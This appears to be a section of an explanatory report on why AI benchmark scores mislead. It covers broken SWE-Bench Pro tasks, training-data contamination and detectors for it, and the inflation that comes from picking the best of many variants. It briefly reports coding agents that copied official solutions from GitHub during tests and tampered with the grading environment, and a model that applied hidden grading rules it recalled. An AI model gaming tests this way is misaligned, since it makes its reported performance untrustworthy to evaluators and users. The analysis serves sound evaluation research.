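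This selection was less one-sided than the first, since the filter also screened for tests that check too little. The engineers considered such tests the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark. But neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so some of those may be broken too.

A top score of 80.3% is surprisingly high for a benchmark with that many broken tasks. Even if the best model passed every sound task, between 8 and 14 points of its score came from tasks that one of the reviews judged broken. Weak tests can explain some of this, and lucky guesses at unstated requirements may explain more. The Decoder also reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro in June after finding that some models cheated by copying solutions from the projects' recorded history.

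OpenAI had an interest in the audit's outcome. In Artificial Analysis's tests, OpenAI's coding agent with GPT-5.5 had scored 31 points on SWE-Bench Pro, against 64 to 84 on other tests. Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI did not publish its verdict on each task. Outsiders therefore can't fully check the finding or use the audit to recalculate old scores with the broken tasks removed.

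Other reviews support the general result, though the share depends on the standard. *SWEPatchTest* (2026), which needed tasks with reliable tests for a different purpose, had a language model rate each task's tests from 0 to 100. With a threshold of 80, it kept 461 of the 731 tasks and rejected 37%. By the same standard, it kept 110 of the 113 tasks in DeepSWE, a newer benchmark, so a high rejection rate is not inevitable.

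### Errors that lower scores and errors that raise them

Two other papers add to the examples from OpenAI's audits. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, describe a repair of that benchmark by its makers. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, wrote stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified. Together these sources show errors in both directions:

| Error | Example | Effect on scores |
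|---|---|---|
| Tests require an unstated detail | The name `get_annotation` | Lowers them |
| Tests cover unmentioned features | Three issues tested, one described | Lowers them |
| Instructions contradict the tests | One space requested, two expected | Lowers them |
| Grading software malfunctions | A program starts 128 processes and crashes | Lowers them |
| Tests check too little | A wrong fix passes because the tests try only easy inputs | Raises them |
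| Instructions reveal the solution | They go through the original fix file by file | Raises them |
| The model looks up the fix during the test | Copying from the project's history | Raises them |
| The model saw the fix in training | Recalling `edit_only` from release notes | Raises them |

Weak tests were a large problem on SWE-bench Verified. Yu and colleagues took 11,041 solutions that had passed the original tests, all from the top 30 agents. They had language models write tests for code that the original tests never ran. They also had the models write plausible but wrong solutions, so that they could add tests to catch those. In one task, the original tests tried only text passwords, so 25 solutions passed that would mishandle a password stored as a number.

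The stronger tests rejected 2,184 solutions, nearly 20%. The leading agent fell to fifth place, with its score going from 78.8% to 62.2%. That 16.6-point drop is much larger than the 95% margin of error, which is 3.6 points for a score of 78.8% on 500 questions.

Stronger tests can be wrong too. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), a review of how researchers judge bug fixes, notes that Yu and colleagues checked their new tests for all 500 problems and found 53 problems where some tests depended on how the original fix worked. They revised or removed those tests before the main evaluation, but the 2,184 rejections still depend on the judgments built into the final tests, so it would be a mistake to treat 62.2% as the agent's true score.

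It is tempting to hope that errors in opposite directions cancel, but they do so only by coincidence. Datacurve, the company that makes DeepSWE, drew 30 SWE-Bench Pro tasks at random and ran ten model setups on them three times each. A language model then judged whether each solution really worked. As VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports, the benchmark's tests had rejected 24% of the correct solutions and accepted 8.5% of the wrong ones. If those rates held for every model, a model that really solves a share t of the tasks would score

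> score = 0.76 × t + 0.085 × (1 − t)

A model that solves 90% would score 69%, and one that solves 60% would score 49%, so a 30-point lead would shrink to 20 points. A model that solves 10% would score 15%. The errors cancel only for a model that solves about 26%.

The actual rates must vary between models and tasks, since this formula never gives more than 76% and the best models had reached 80.3%. Datacurve also had a commercial reason to find fault with a rival, and its judge was a model that can make mistakes. But its tasks were a random sample, so its error rates, unlike OpenAI's 59.4%, are estimates for the whole benchmark. The sample is small, and 30 runs on each task do not add any tasks to it.

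An audit can guard against one-sided selection by checking successes as well as failures. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) did this in *Life After Benchmark Saturation* for CORE-Bench Hard, a set of 45 tasks in which an agent must reproduce a scientific paper's results from its code. They checked whether answers marked wrong had solved the task, whether answers marked right had really reproduced the work, and whether the agent could have read any of the answers from a file that already contained the result. They found errors in 15 tasks and shortcuts in 20. Most of these problems had been hard to detect earlier because weaker agents never got far enough to reach them.

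### The makers' reply

Scale AI responded to the criticism of SWE-Bench Pro in October 2026 with the repaired version, which it built with Reflection AI. Dan and colleagues concede that a growing share of agents' remaining failures came from problems in the tasks. They reviewed all 731 tasks, repaired 391 and discarded 89, together 66% of the benchmark.

That figure is not comparable with OpenAI's 30%, because many of the repairs were minor. For 223 tasks, the only specific change was to the grading files, often to run just the relevant tests instead of the whole project's. Another 15 tasks were reworded without correcting a defect. When each task is counted once, by its main problem, 403 of the 480 had the kinds of defects that make correct solutions fail, and 56 had defects that make a task too easy.

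If an instruction left something out, the engineers added it, and a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor its solution had to solve the task from the new text alone. If the hidden tests were at fault, the engineers generally discarded the task, and they never rewrote a test to agree with an instruction. In one group of repairs, they revised 27 instructions. Every agent setup had failed 18 of those tasks before the repair. Afterward, all the leading systems solved 15 of the tasks, which suggests that the agents had already been capable of the work.

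Copying had a large effect in the other direction. While the tests still allowed internet access, one leading model copied the official solution from the code-sharing site GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks. The other 114 are worth 16 points on a 731-task benchmark. The new version cuts off the internet while the agent works. It also grades the solution on a clean copy of the project, because some agents had tampered with the software around the solution.

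On the 642 remaining tasks, Claude Opus 5 scores 99.4%, with a 95% interval from 98.4% to 99.8%. The interval doesn't account for fixes the model may have seen in training. All the tasks come from public projects, and the fixes are older than the models. Dan and colleagues acknowledge that their precautions prevent a model from looking up a fix during the test but not from remembering one.

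## What does contamination do to a score and to its variance?

Contamination raises a model's score. It also makes the score vary less from run to run if the model has memorized the answers firmly enough, so a contaminated result can look more reliable. Several tests can detect contamination, but none can rule it out.

### How test questions get into training data

In *pretraining*, a model learns to continue text collected from the internet. In *post-training*, developers train it further on selected examples and tasks, for instance by rewarding correct answers. Benchmark questions can enter the training data at either stage.

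Pretraining data can include the benchmark's own files. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (*Reasoning or Memorization?*, 2025) point to public code repositories that store benchmark problems alongside their official solutions. Questions also reach pretraining data indirectly, through blog posts, teaching materials and written-up solutions (Reddy M and Karmakar, *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, 2026).

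In post-training, a developer may use a question-and-answer dataset that happens to contain benchmark items, or may add such items deliberately to raise a model's leaderboard rank. Developers also train on text generated by other models, which may have memorized a benchmark. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (Song, An and colleagues, 2026) argues that deleting exact copies of the questions can leave paraphrases, solution fragments and synthetic variants in the data. According to *Generalization or Memorization* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), even a new benchmark may contain material that was already in the training data.

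### Why a memorized answer hardly varies

If a model answers a question correctly with probability p, the decoding variance of one answer is p(1 − p). This variance is 0.24 when p is 0.6 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99.

The 300 leaked questions in the last section's example raised the expected score by 12 points and lowered the decoding standard error of one run from 1.55 to 1.30 points. If all 1,000 questions had leaked and the model got each one right 99% of the time, the standard error would be 0.3 points.

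Weak memorization can have the opposite effect, because p(1 − p) is largest at one half. A hard question that goes from a 10% to a 50% chance of success makes the score less steady. Dong and colleagues trained models on benchmark questions and varied how often each model saw them. In one of their setups, the scores were:

| Times the model saw the questions | Pass@1 | Highest possible decoding variance per answer |
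|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.9% | 0.17 |
| 1 | 25.7% | 0.19 |
| 7 | 55.3% | 0.25 |
| 14 | 84.6% | 0.13 |
| 20 | 93.0% | 0.07 |

The last column is p(1 − p), where p is the average score. This is an upper limit on the variance, and the true variance is lower if some questions are harder than others. The limit rises at first and drops below its starting level only after many exposures. A single exposure moved the score by 4 points but would barely change the variance.

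### Looking for answers that are too alike

Dong and colleagues built CDD, a detector for this loss of variation in the text of the answers. For each question, it collects one answer at temperature zero and 50 at temperature 0.8. For each of the 50, it counts the fewest tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to produce the temperature-zero answer. An answer is "close" if that count is at most 5% of the longest answer's length. If more than 1% of the answers are close, CDD flags the question as leaked.

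CDD relies on the fact that a model rarely writes the same long text twice by chance. If a model gives each token it writes an average probability of 0.95, the chance of writing the same 100 tokens again is well under 1%. Dong and colleagues created test cases by deliberately contaminating models. CDD was right on 71.5% of the code cases and 70.6% of the grade-school math cases, while the best competing methods reached 56.3% and 65.6%.

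They also applied CDD to two versions of ChatGPT, with a stricter rule that flagged a question only if more than 20% of the answers were identical to the temperature-zero answer. CDD flagged 24% of HumanEval questions for the older version and 41% for the newer one. It flagged none of 90 easy programming problems published after the training data ended. But ChatGPT solved only 6% to 8% of those 90 problems, and a model that fails most problems is less likely to write the same program twice. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether ChatGPT repeated its HumanEval answers because it had memorized them or because it could solve the problems.

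Competence also makes a model consistent. Suppose 30% of a benchmark's questions have leaked and a model always gets them right. Through skill, it also always gets half of the other questions right. It then gets the same 65% of the questions right every time, and fewer than half of those have leaked. Fable 5's very steady scores on EvoWeb are therefore no reason on their own to suspect a leak.

CDD avoids part of this problem by comparing wording instead of marks, since a competent model can word a correct solution in many ways. This helps less when answers are short, and even less after reinforcement learning. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, found that such training can make a model's outputs nearly deterministic even on questions it has never seen. They put half the questions from several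 tests into the reinforcement learning data of two models and tested whether detectors could tell the two halves apart. The chance that CDD ranked a random leaked question above a random clean one averaged 0.51 for one model and 0.50 for the other, where guessing would give 0.5.

Their own method asks the model for a solution and then for a different one, and compares how certain the model was at each token of the two. The theory is that a model has more difficulty departing from a solution that training rewarded. The method averaged 0.70 and 0.64, which is better than guessing but far too weak to show that a model was trained on a particular question. Each of the two AIME contests in the test had only 15 leaked questions and 15 that had not leaked, so a result of 0.72 on one of them has a standard error of about 0.09.

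CDD can also miss leaks from ordinary training on worked answers. In *No Memorization, No Detection*, Sela (2026) leaked questions from three benchmarks to small models (70 to 410 million parameters), varying the number of copies and how much of the model the training could change. CDD exceeded 55% accuracy in only 7 of the 27 conditions for the largest model, while *perplexity*, a measure of how improbable a text is according to the model, did so in 26. When the training data contained each leaked question once, CDD was at or near chance in all nine conditions. The models had learned from the questions but still worded their answers differently each time.

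Sela's models are tiny by current standards, and larger models memorize more easily. But when Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten detectors, including CDD, on contaminated reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, most of the detectors performed close to chance (*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*).

### Models that recite the test

A model that writes out a test question that was not in its prompt provides much better evidence of contamination. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026), Qin, Xie and colleagues looked for this in four public *base models*, which have been pretrained but not yet trained to hold a conversation.

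Evaluators usually test a base model by giving it several solved examples and then a question from the benchmark. The evaluation software stops the model after it answers. Qin and colleagues removed this stopping rule, so the model kept writing questions and answers in the same format. They compared this extra text with the benchmark, excluding the current question and the solved examples.

A test question counted as leaked only if the model reproduced the complete question, all its answer options or accompanying text, and the reference answer, together in one item. Differences in capital letters and spacing didn't matter, but a paraphrase did not count, and neither did a different program that also worked. These are some of the results from the 20 benchmarks:

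| Share of questions recited | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (code) | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA (basic science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K (grade-school math) | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA-Main (graduate science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| MMLU (57 subjects) | <0.1% | <0.1% | 0.5% | 6.9% |
| MATH-500 (competition math) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

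After solving one HumanEval problem, Baidu's ERNIE model wrote out the next four in their original order, including the misspelling "examble". Programming skill cannot explain this, and the order suggests that the training data contained the test file or a copy of it, though we can't tell from this whether anyone put it there on purpose.

Matches can be misleading when a benchmark's questions resemble one another. WinoGrande consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one word and have opposite answers, so a model can produce one from the other. All four models matched 13% to 14% of it, and Qin and colleagues do not count this as evidence of a leak.

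A zero means that this probe found no match, but it does not establish that the training data were clean. For example, ERNIE reproduced 2% of MATH-500 under a looser rule that requires only the question text, but 0% under the strict rule.

### The Anti-Hack score

To measure how much a result depends on leaked questions, Qin and colleagues recalculate it with every recited question marked wrong and the total number of questions unchanged. They call this the *Anti-Hack score*. Averaged over the 20 benchmarks, it changes the order of the models:

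| Base model | Original average | Anti-Hack average |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last, and Hy3-preview moves from third to first. The new order stays the same under the looser rule that requires only the question text.

The original scores give no hint of the problem. ERNIE scores 100% on HumanEval, with a Wilson interval from 97.7% to 100%.

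The Anti-Hack score understates ability, because a model may be able to solve a question that it has also memorized. ERNIE recited 158 of the 164 HumanEval problems, which count as wrong whatever it answers, and it solved the other 6. Its Anti-Hack score of 3.7% is therefore the highest it could have got. Marking a question wrong in advance also removes all of the question's variance, as memorizing the answer does.

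Accuracy on the questions that ERNIE did not recite is more informative. It can be calculated by dividing the Anti-Hack score by the share of questions not recited:

| Benchmark | ERNIE's original score | Anti-Hack score | Accuracy on questions not recited |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 100% | 3.7% | 100% (6 of 6) |
| OpenBookQA | 98.6% | 14.2% | 97% |
| GSM8K | 91.2% | 17.2% | 86% to 87% |
| GPQA-Main | 59.2% | 32.8% | 50% |

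ERNIE's lead on GPQA-Main disappears when the questions it recited are excluded. It gets 50% of the remaining questions right, and the other three models score between 48% and 51%. On GSM8K, its 86% to 87% is still at least as good as the others' results, so it ranks last overall partly because the zero-credit rule is harsh. These figures may still be too high, because the model could know questions that it did not write out. The remaining questions may also be easier or harder than the ones it recited.

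The same arithmetic shows that a leak does not always push p close to 1. ERNIE correctly answered 76% of the recited GPQA-Main questions and about 92% of the recited GSM8K questions. It could write out a question with its correct answer in one context and still answer that question incorrectly when asked.

The score also depends heavily on the matching rule. HumanEval+ reuses HumanEval's questions with stricter tests, and its reference solutions can differ from HumanEval's. ERNIE reproduced the text of nearly all the questions but few of the HumanEval+ solutions, so its Anti-Hack score is 78.7% on HumanEval+ and 3.7% on HumanEval.

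Dong and colleagues proposed a different correction, which discards exact duplicates and answers that nearly match the temperature-zero answer. In the setup described earlier, it lowered the score after 20 exposures from 93.0% to 30.8%, not far above the clean model's 21.9%. But it could also discard the correct answers of a competent model that words its solutions consistently.

### Recalling the grader's rules

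Coding agents can reveal a leak by following rules they were never given, as GPT-5.2 did with a Django parameter on SWE-bench Verified. Qin and colleagues describe a November 2026 report by Schaeffer and Räuker on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of computer tasks with hidden tests. The model Kimi K3.1 Pro stated grading rules that appear only in those tests in 23% of its attempts, while its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did. When the task was edited to contradict such a rule, K3.1 Pro kept applying the original rule.

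Qin and colleagues repeated the experiment with one attempt per task and a language model as judge. K3.1 Pro stated apparent hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks while solving them, and K3 on 1. They also wrote the beginning of each model's reasoning to prompt it to list its instructions. K3.1 Pro then listed at least one apparent hidden rule on 34 of 66 tasks, and K3 on 6.

In one task, the agent must harmonize a melody in the style of a Bach chorale. The instructions don't include vocal ranges, but K3.1 Pro listed all four ranges that the hidden test checks. Guessing is an unlikely explanation for most of the cases, given the large difference between the two models and K3.1 Pro's persistence after the task had changed. Still, a musician could guess plausible ranges, and K3's few matches may be guesses or mistakes by the judge.

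### Gains from random rewards

In 2025, researchers noticed that reinforcement learning improved some Qwen models on standard math tests even when the rewards were random. The models could not have learned any mathematics from such rewards. Wu and colleagues suspected that the training was bringing out memorized answers.

When given only the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and answered 53.6% correctly. Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size from Meta, completed 3.8% and answered 2.4% correctly. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, Qwen completed none and answered 2% correctly.

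Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic problems with random numbers and operations, which no model could have seen. Training with correct rewards steadily improved Qwen on these problems. Random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined its performance.

Their explanation involves a limit on how far each training step can change a token's probability, usually 20% in either direction. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which a probability cannot reach, so the limit restrains decreases but not increases. As a result, even random rewards tend to push an already likely token closer to certainty. A token at 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6, which restrain changes in both directions. On this account, random rewards make memorized answers more certain, which both raises the score and lowers its variance.

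Wu and colleagues slightly overstate their results when they say they rule out mathematical strength as the explanation. The arithmetic problems were new, but they were also long calculations with decimal answers rather than competition problems, and the experiment gave partial credit. Part of the gain on MATH-500 came from the question format, since Qwen already scored about as high before training when the researchers left out the usual chat formatting.

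*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. During training with incorrect rewards, Qwen assigned higher probability to the correct answers to MATH-500 but lower probability to the text as a whole. Llama did not show this pattern. The researchers could increase or suppress the gains on contaminated tests by strengthening or weakening particular parts of the network. Qwen also improved slightly on LiveMathBench. It improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random, which suggests that it had learned to present its answers better.

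"A Sober Look" found that LIMR's gain on AIME'24 did not carry over to AIME'25. LIMR started from the same Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Given 60% of each problem, that model completed 6 of the 30 problems from 2024 word for word and none from 2025. Memorization is therefore a plausible reason for part of the gap.

### Rewording the questions

An evaluator who cannot see the training data can reword the questions and check whether the score falls. Reddy M and Karmakar did this in March 2026 with 100 questions from MMLU, about 17 in each of six subjects. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, wrote two new versions of each. One was a paraphrase, and the other described the main people or things in the question indirectly instead of naming them. Six models answered all three versions at temperature zero:

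| Model | Original | Paraphrased | Indirect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 83.3% | 69.8% | 68.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 77.1% | 63.5% | 62.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.7% | 57.3% | 61.5% |
| GPT-4o | 58.8% | 67.7% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.9% | 46.9% | 49.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.2% | 33.3% | 26.0% |
| Average | 61.5% | 56.4% | 54.5% |

The drops of about 14 points for Qwen3 and Llama are probably too large to be chance, but memorization may not be the cause. An indirect description makes a question harder for people too, and a rewrite can introduce ambiguity. GPT-4o, which wrote the new versions, was the only model that did no worse on the indirect ones.

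There are other reasons to be cautious about these results. DeepSeek-R1 scored 29.2%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, possibly because the software failed to read its answers. The average original score is 61.5% in the results by model but 66.0% in the results by subject, although both should cover the same answers. The average drop is 7.0 points by the first figure and 11.5 by the second. Reddy M and Karmakar report the largest drops in law and ethics, 19.8 points each, but each drop is based on about 17 questions.

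In another test, the models had to supply the text of a hidden wrong answer option. They reproduced it exactly 14.2% of the time on average. These exact matches are better evidence of memorization than the 47.4% of cases in which the models restored a missing word in the question, because a model can often infer the word from the rest of the sentence. The paper's headline figure, that 72.5% of questions showed signs of memorization, combines these restored words with partial matches for the hidden options, so it is too high to use as a contamination rate.

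Song and colleagues had a model rewrite 100 questions by deleting information and adding noise, then combined several damaged versions. Some models scored higher on the combined versions than on a faithful copy, which they attribute to reactivated memories. But several rewrites also give a model several chances to interpret a question, so the result is only indirect evidence of contamination.

### What each test can establish

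The tests differ in the access they need and in what they can miss:

| Test | Access needed | What a positive result supports | What a negative result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for shared wording | Training data | The text was in the data | Paraphrases, translations and any data not searched |
| Token probabilities | The model's probabilities | The text is unusually familiar to the model | Leaks during reinforcement learning |
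| Similarity of repeated answers | Answers only | The model has settled on one text | Exposure without word-for-word memory |
| Completing or continuing questions | Answers only | The model saw the text in training | Questions it knows but doesn't recite |
| Rewording | Answers only | The score depends on the wording | Memory of the solution behind the wording |

Searching the training data gives the most direct evidence of contamination, but usually only the developer can do it, and often only for part of the data. *From Zero to Hero* (2026) reports an Armenian model's perfect score on 50 science questions. None of the questions shared an eight-word sequence with the developers' training data, and the paper concludes that the score reflected capability. But the developers had built the model from an existing one that already scored 86% on the same questions, and their search did not cover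 that model's pretraining data.

Contamination tests based on probabilities need a comparison with a model that cannot have seen the benchmark. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) used a test that flags a question if showing the model other questions from the same benchmark makes the question's text less probable. The test flagged 45.9% of the MATH problems for the recent model Qwen3-4B, but it also flagged 14.9% for Pythia-1.4B, whose training data are older than the benchmark. Some of the flags for Qwen may therefore be false alarms too.

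## Can a model be fitted to a benchmark without seeing its answers?

Yes, the scores alone are enough to fit a model to a benchmark. A developer who tests several versions of a model and keeps the one with the highest score favors versions that happen to suit those questions. None of the questions has to enter the training data, so the contamination tests in the last section would not detect this kind of fitting.

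### The best of twenty equal models

Suppose a developer trains 20 variants of a model, all with a true accuracy of 70% on the kind of question in a benchmark, and runs each variant once. Each score differs from 70% by an independent random amount, with a standard error of 2 points. The largest of 20 independent draws from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard errors above the center, so the highest-scoring variant has an expected score of 73.7%, which is 3.7 points above its true accuracy.

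The excess grows slowly with the number of variants:

| Equal variants tested | Expected excess of the winner, in points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 2.3 |
| 20 | 3.7 |
| 100 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 6.5 |

The usual confidence interval does not account for picking the best of 20 variants. The winner's 95% interval contains the true score of 70% only if none of the variants scored more than 1.96 standard errors too high, which has a probability of 0.975^20, or about 60%.

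Rerunning the winner removes only part of its excess. Say the 2-point standard deviation consists of 1.6 points from decoding and 1.2 from the choice of questions (the squares, 2.56 and 1.44, add up to 4). The 1.2 covers only effects specific to one variant, because questions that are easy for all 20 raise every score together and don't change which one wins. The winner's excess splits in proportion to the variances, so about 2.4 points come from lucky answers and 1.3 from questions that suit this variant. Over 64 reruns the lucky answers average out and the score settles near 71.3%. More runs won't bring it any lower, but on new questions the model would score 70%.

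If the developer runs all 20 variants 64 times before choosing, each standard error falls to 1.2 points and the winner's expected excess falls to 2.3. But 2.2 of those points now come from the fit between the variant and the questions, compared with 1.3 before, because little decoding luck is left and the choice of questions decides which variant wins. The extra runs still help if some variants really are better, because they make a better one more likely to win.

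How much of the 3.7 points would survive reruns depends on the benchmark. In Wang's comparisons on MATH500, the part of the standard error due to the questions was typically less than half the part due to decoding. At that ratio, less than a fifth of the 3.7 points would remain. Small tests inflate the best score more overall. On the 30-problem contest in the opening section, decoding alone gives one run a standard error of 4.1 points, so the best of 20 equal models would appear 7.7 points better than it is.

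The solution is to score the winner on questions that were not used to choose it. Its expected score on those questions is 70%, even on a single run.

### What a held-out test set guarantees

Machine learning researchers call a test set that they keep apart from the training data a *holdout set*. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, state the usual guarantee for one. If k models are fixed independently of a test set of n randomly drawn questions, the probability that any of the k scores misses the model's true accuracy by more than ε is at most

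> 2k × e^(−2ε²n)

With 1,000 questions, this gives a 95% margin of 4.3 points for one model, 5.8 for 20 and 9.4 for a million. The margin grows slowly because it depends on k only through a logarithm. An evaluator who knows that a developer tried 20 variants, all chosen in advance, can account for them by widening the interval.

The classical confidence bounds fail once developers use earlier scores to decide what to try next, which researchers call *adaptive* reuse. A developer may see that a new mix of training data raised the score, change the mix further in the same direction and test again. Each new model then depends on the test questions, even though the developer has seen only total scores. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) attributes the bounds' failure to this loss of independence.

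An experiment by Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, gives an idea of how large the error can get. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 measurements of pure noise and a label decided by a coin flip. No method can predict such labels more than 50% of the time. Their simulated analyst then did something quite ordinary:

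1. Compute how strongly each measurement correlates with the label, in the training set and in the holdout set.
2. Keep the measurements whose correlations point the same way in both sets and are not tiny in either.
3. Take the 500 with the strongest training correlations and let them vote on each label.

The resulting program scored over 63% on the holdout set and 50% on fresh data. The standard error of a score on 10,000 examples is half a point, so the holdout score was about 26 standard errors too high. The analyst had used the holdout set only to check correlations. By luck, each of the 500 measurements in the vote matched the holdout labels slightly better than chance, and the vote combined these small advantages. Dwork and colleagues note that resampling methods such as the bootstrap would not have corrected the inflated score.

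### Revealing less about the test

One response is to limit what each test result reveals. In *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014) asked how many adaptively chosen quantities an analyst can estimate correctly from one dataset. If the analyst receives exact averages, the amount of data needed can grow in proportion to the number of estimates, which is no better than collecting new data each time. If a little random noise is added to every answer, the amount needed grows roughly with the square root of that number. The less exact answers lead to more accurate conclusions because the noise hides small accidents of the dataset that the analyst would otherwise build on.

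The 2015 paper turns this into a practical tool called Thresholdout. The analyst submits a model, and the program compares its accuracy on the training and holdout sets. If the two accuracies are close, it returns the training accuracy, so the analyst learns only that they agree. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout accuracy with noise added. In the pure-noise experiment, Thresholdout kept the analyst from overfitting the holdout set.

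Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for competitions. It publishes a new score only if it beats the contestant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. Contestants therefore can't learn from small changes in score. The method relies on the assumption that a researcher cares only whether a model has improved on the best so far, which *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, calls the leaderboard principle. The worst-case error grows with the square root of the number of submissions for an ordinary leaderboard, but with the cube root of that number's logarithm for the Ladder.

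These guarantees are loose for language model benchmarks. Ignoring constant factors, the Ladder's error bound for 1,000 submissions and 1,000 questions is about 19 points. Blum and Hardt prove that no method can guarantee an error much below about 8 points, by the same rough calculation. The tools also require someone to control access to the answers, because anyone who can download a benchmark with its answers can score a thousand variants without using the Ladder.

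### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Outsiders rarely learn how many variants a developer tried. Chatbot Arena is a partial exception. On this website, people enter a prompt, compare the answers of two anonymous models and vote for one, and the votes produce an Elo-like rating. For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) collected sample comparisons from January to March 2025 and identified the developers of unreleased models. They found 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and 10 from Google. Developers could see how each variant did and publish only the one they liked.

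To measure the benefit, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them on the leaderboard. They also submitted two versions of a larger model, both candidates for release. Those scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

Arena, the organization that runs the site, replied that the identical copies' confidence intervals overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a developer can exploit ordinary noise by picking the higher of two scores.

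*The Leaderboard Illusion* and Arena disagree mainly about how much developers gain by testing many variants. The paper simulates this but gives inconsistent figures for the gain, about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. Arena objects that the simulation's result depends on how much the variants differ, which Singh and colleagues chose arbitrarily. In its own analysis, Arena estimates the bias at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

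A quick calculation supports Arena's order of magnitude. If each variant gets 3,000 independent votes against equally good opponents, the standard error of its rating is about 6 points, and the best of 50 equally good variants would be overrated by about 14 points. With 1,000 votes each, it would be overrated by about 25 points. Gains of 50 or 100 points would require voters to prefer some variants to others, and part of the gain would then be real, at least on Arena.

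Arena also argues that the bias fades as new votes come in. This gives its leaderboard an advantage over a fixed benchmark, because new votes bring new prompts from new users and so remove the luck in the questions as well as in the answers. But the bias fades slowly if the old votes stay in the calculation. After 3,000 selected votes, another 3,000 fresh ones would only halve it.

Collecting new votes does not prevent a model from being fitted to voters' preferences. In April 2025, the leaderboard's operators said that Meta's experimental Llama 4 Maverick was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). They then added the publicly released version to the leaderboard separately.

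Both sides have an interest in the dispute. Many of the paper's researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose this. They accuse Arena of an unstated policy that favored a few companies. Arena says it published its policy in March 2024 and that any developer may test as many variants as capacity allows. By its own count, Arena had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since the start of 2025.

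Singh and colleagues recommended a cap on private variants, for example three at a time, and permanent publication of every result. Arena adopted neither recommendation. In September 2025, it introduced a "preliminary" tag for models tested anonymously before release, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025). The tag stays until enough fresh votes arrive. The policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* still allows developers to test multiple variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a variant during testing. The tag is a sensible warning, but a count of the variants tested would let readers estimate the bias.

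### Practicing for the type of question

Developers can also prepare a model for a kind of test without using the test's questions or selecting on its scores. For example, they can add question-and-answer exercises to the pretraining data, or choose the data mix by its effect on benchmarks. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this *training on the test task*. They don't regard it as cheating, but they show that it can distort comparisons between models.

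"Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence" tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters on MMLU and GSM8K, and split them into models trained before and after November 2023. For the same amount of pretraining compute, the newer models scored much higher. Every model was then trained further on the same data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 math exercises for GSM8K. The older models improved far more, and the gap closed.

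As a check, they took only the older models and compared them with copies of the same models that had been given this practice. That produced a gap much like the original one, and further training for both versions removed it:

| Average lead, in points | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models over older ones | 7.3 | 19.1 |
| The same, after equal practice for all | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Older models with practice over the same models without | 8.6 | 22.3 |
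| The same, after further practice for all | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Memorized answers probably don't explain the newer models' lead on MMLU. On two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, the evaluation software normally picks the answer to whose text the model assigns the highest probability, and the newer models had no significant lead in that format. When the researchers rewrote the same questions with lettered options, as on MMLU, the newer models led by about as much as they did on MMLU. Leaked answers should have helped in both formats, so the newer models had apparently become better at answering questions with lettered options.

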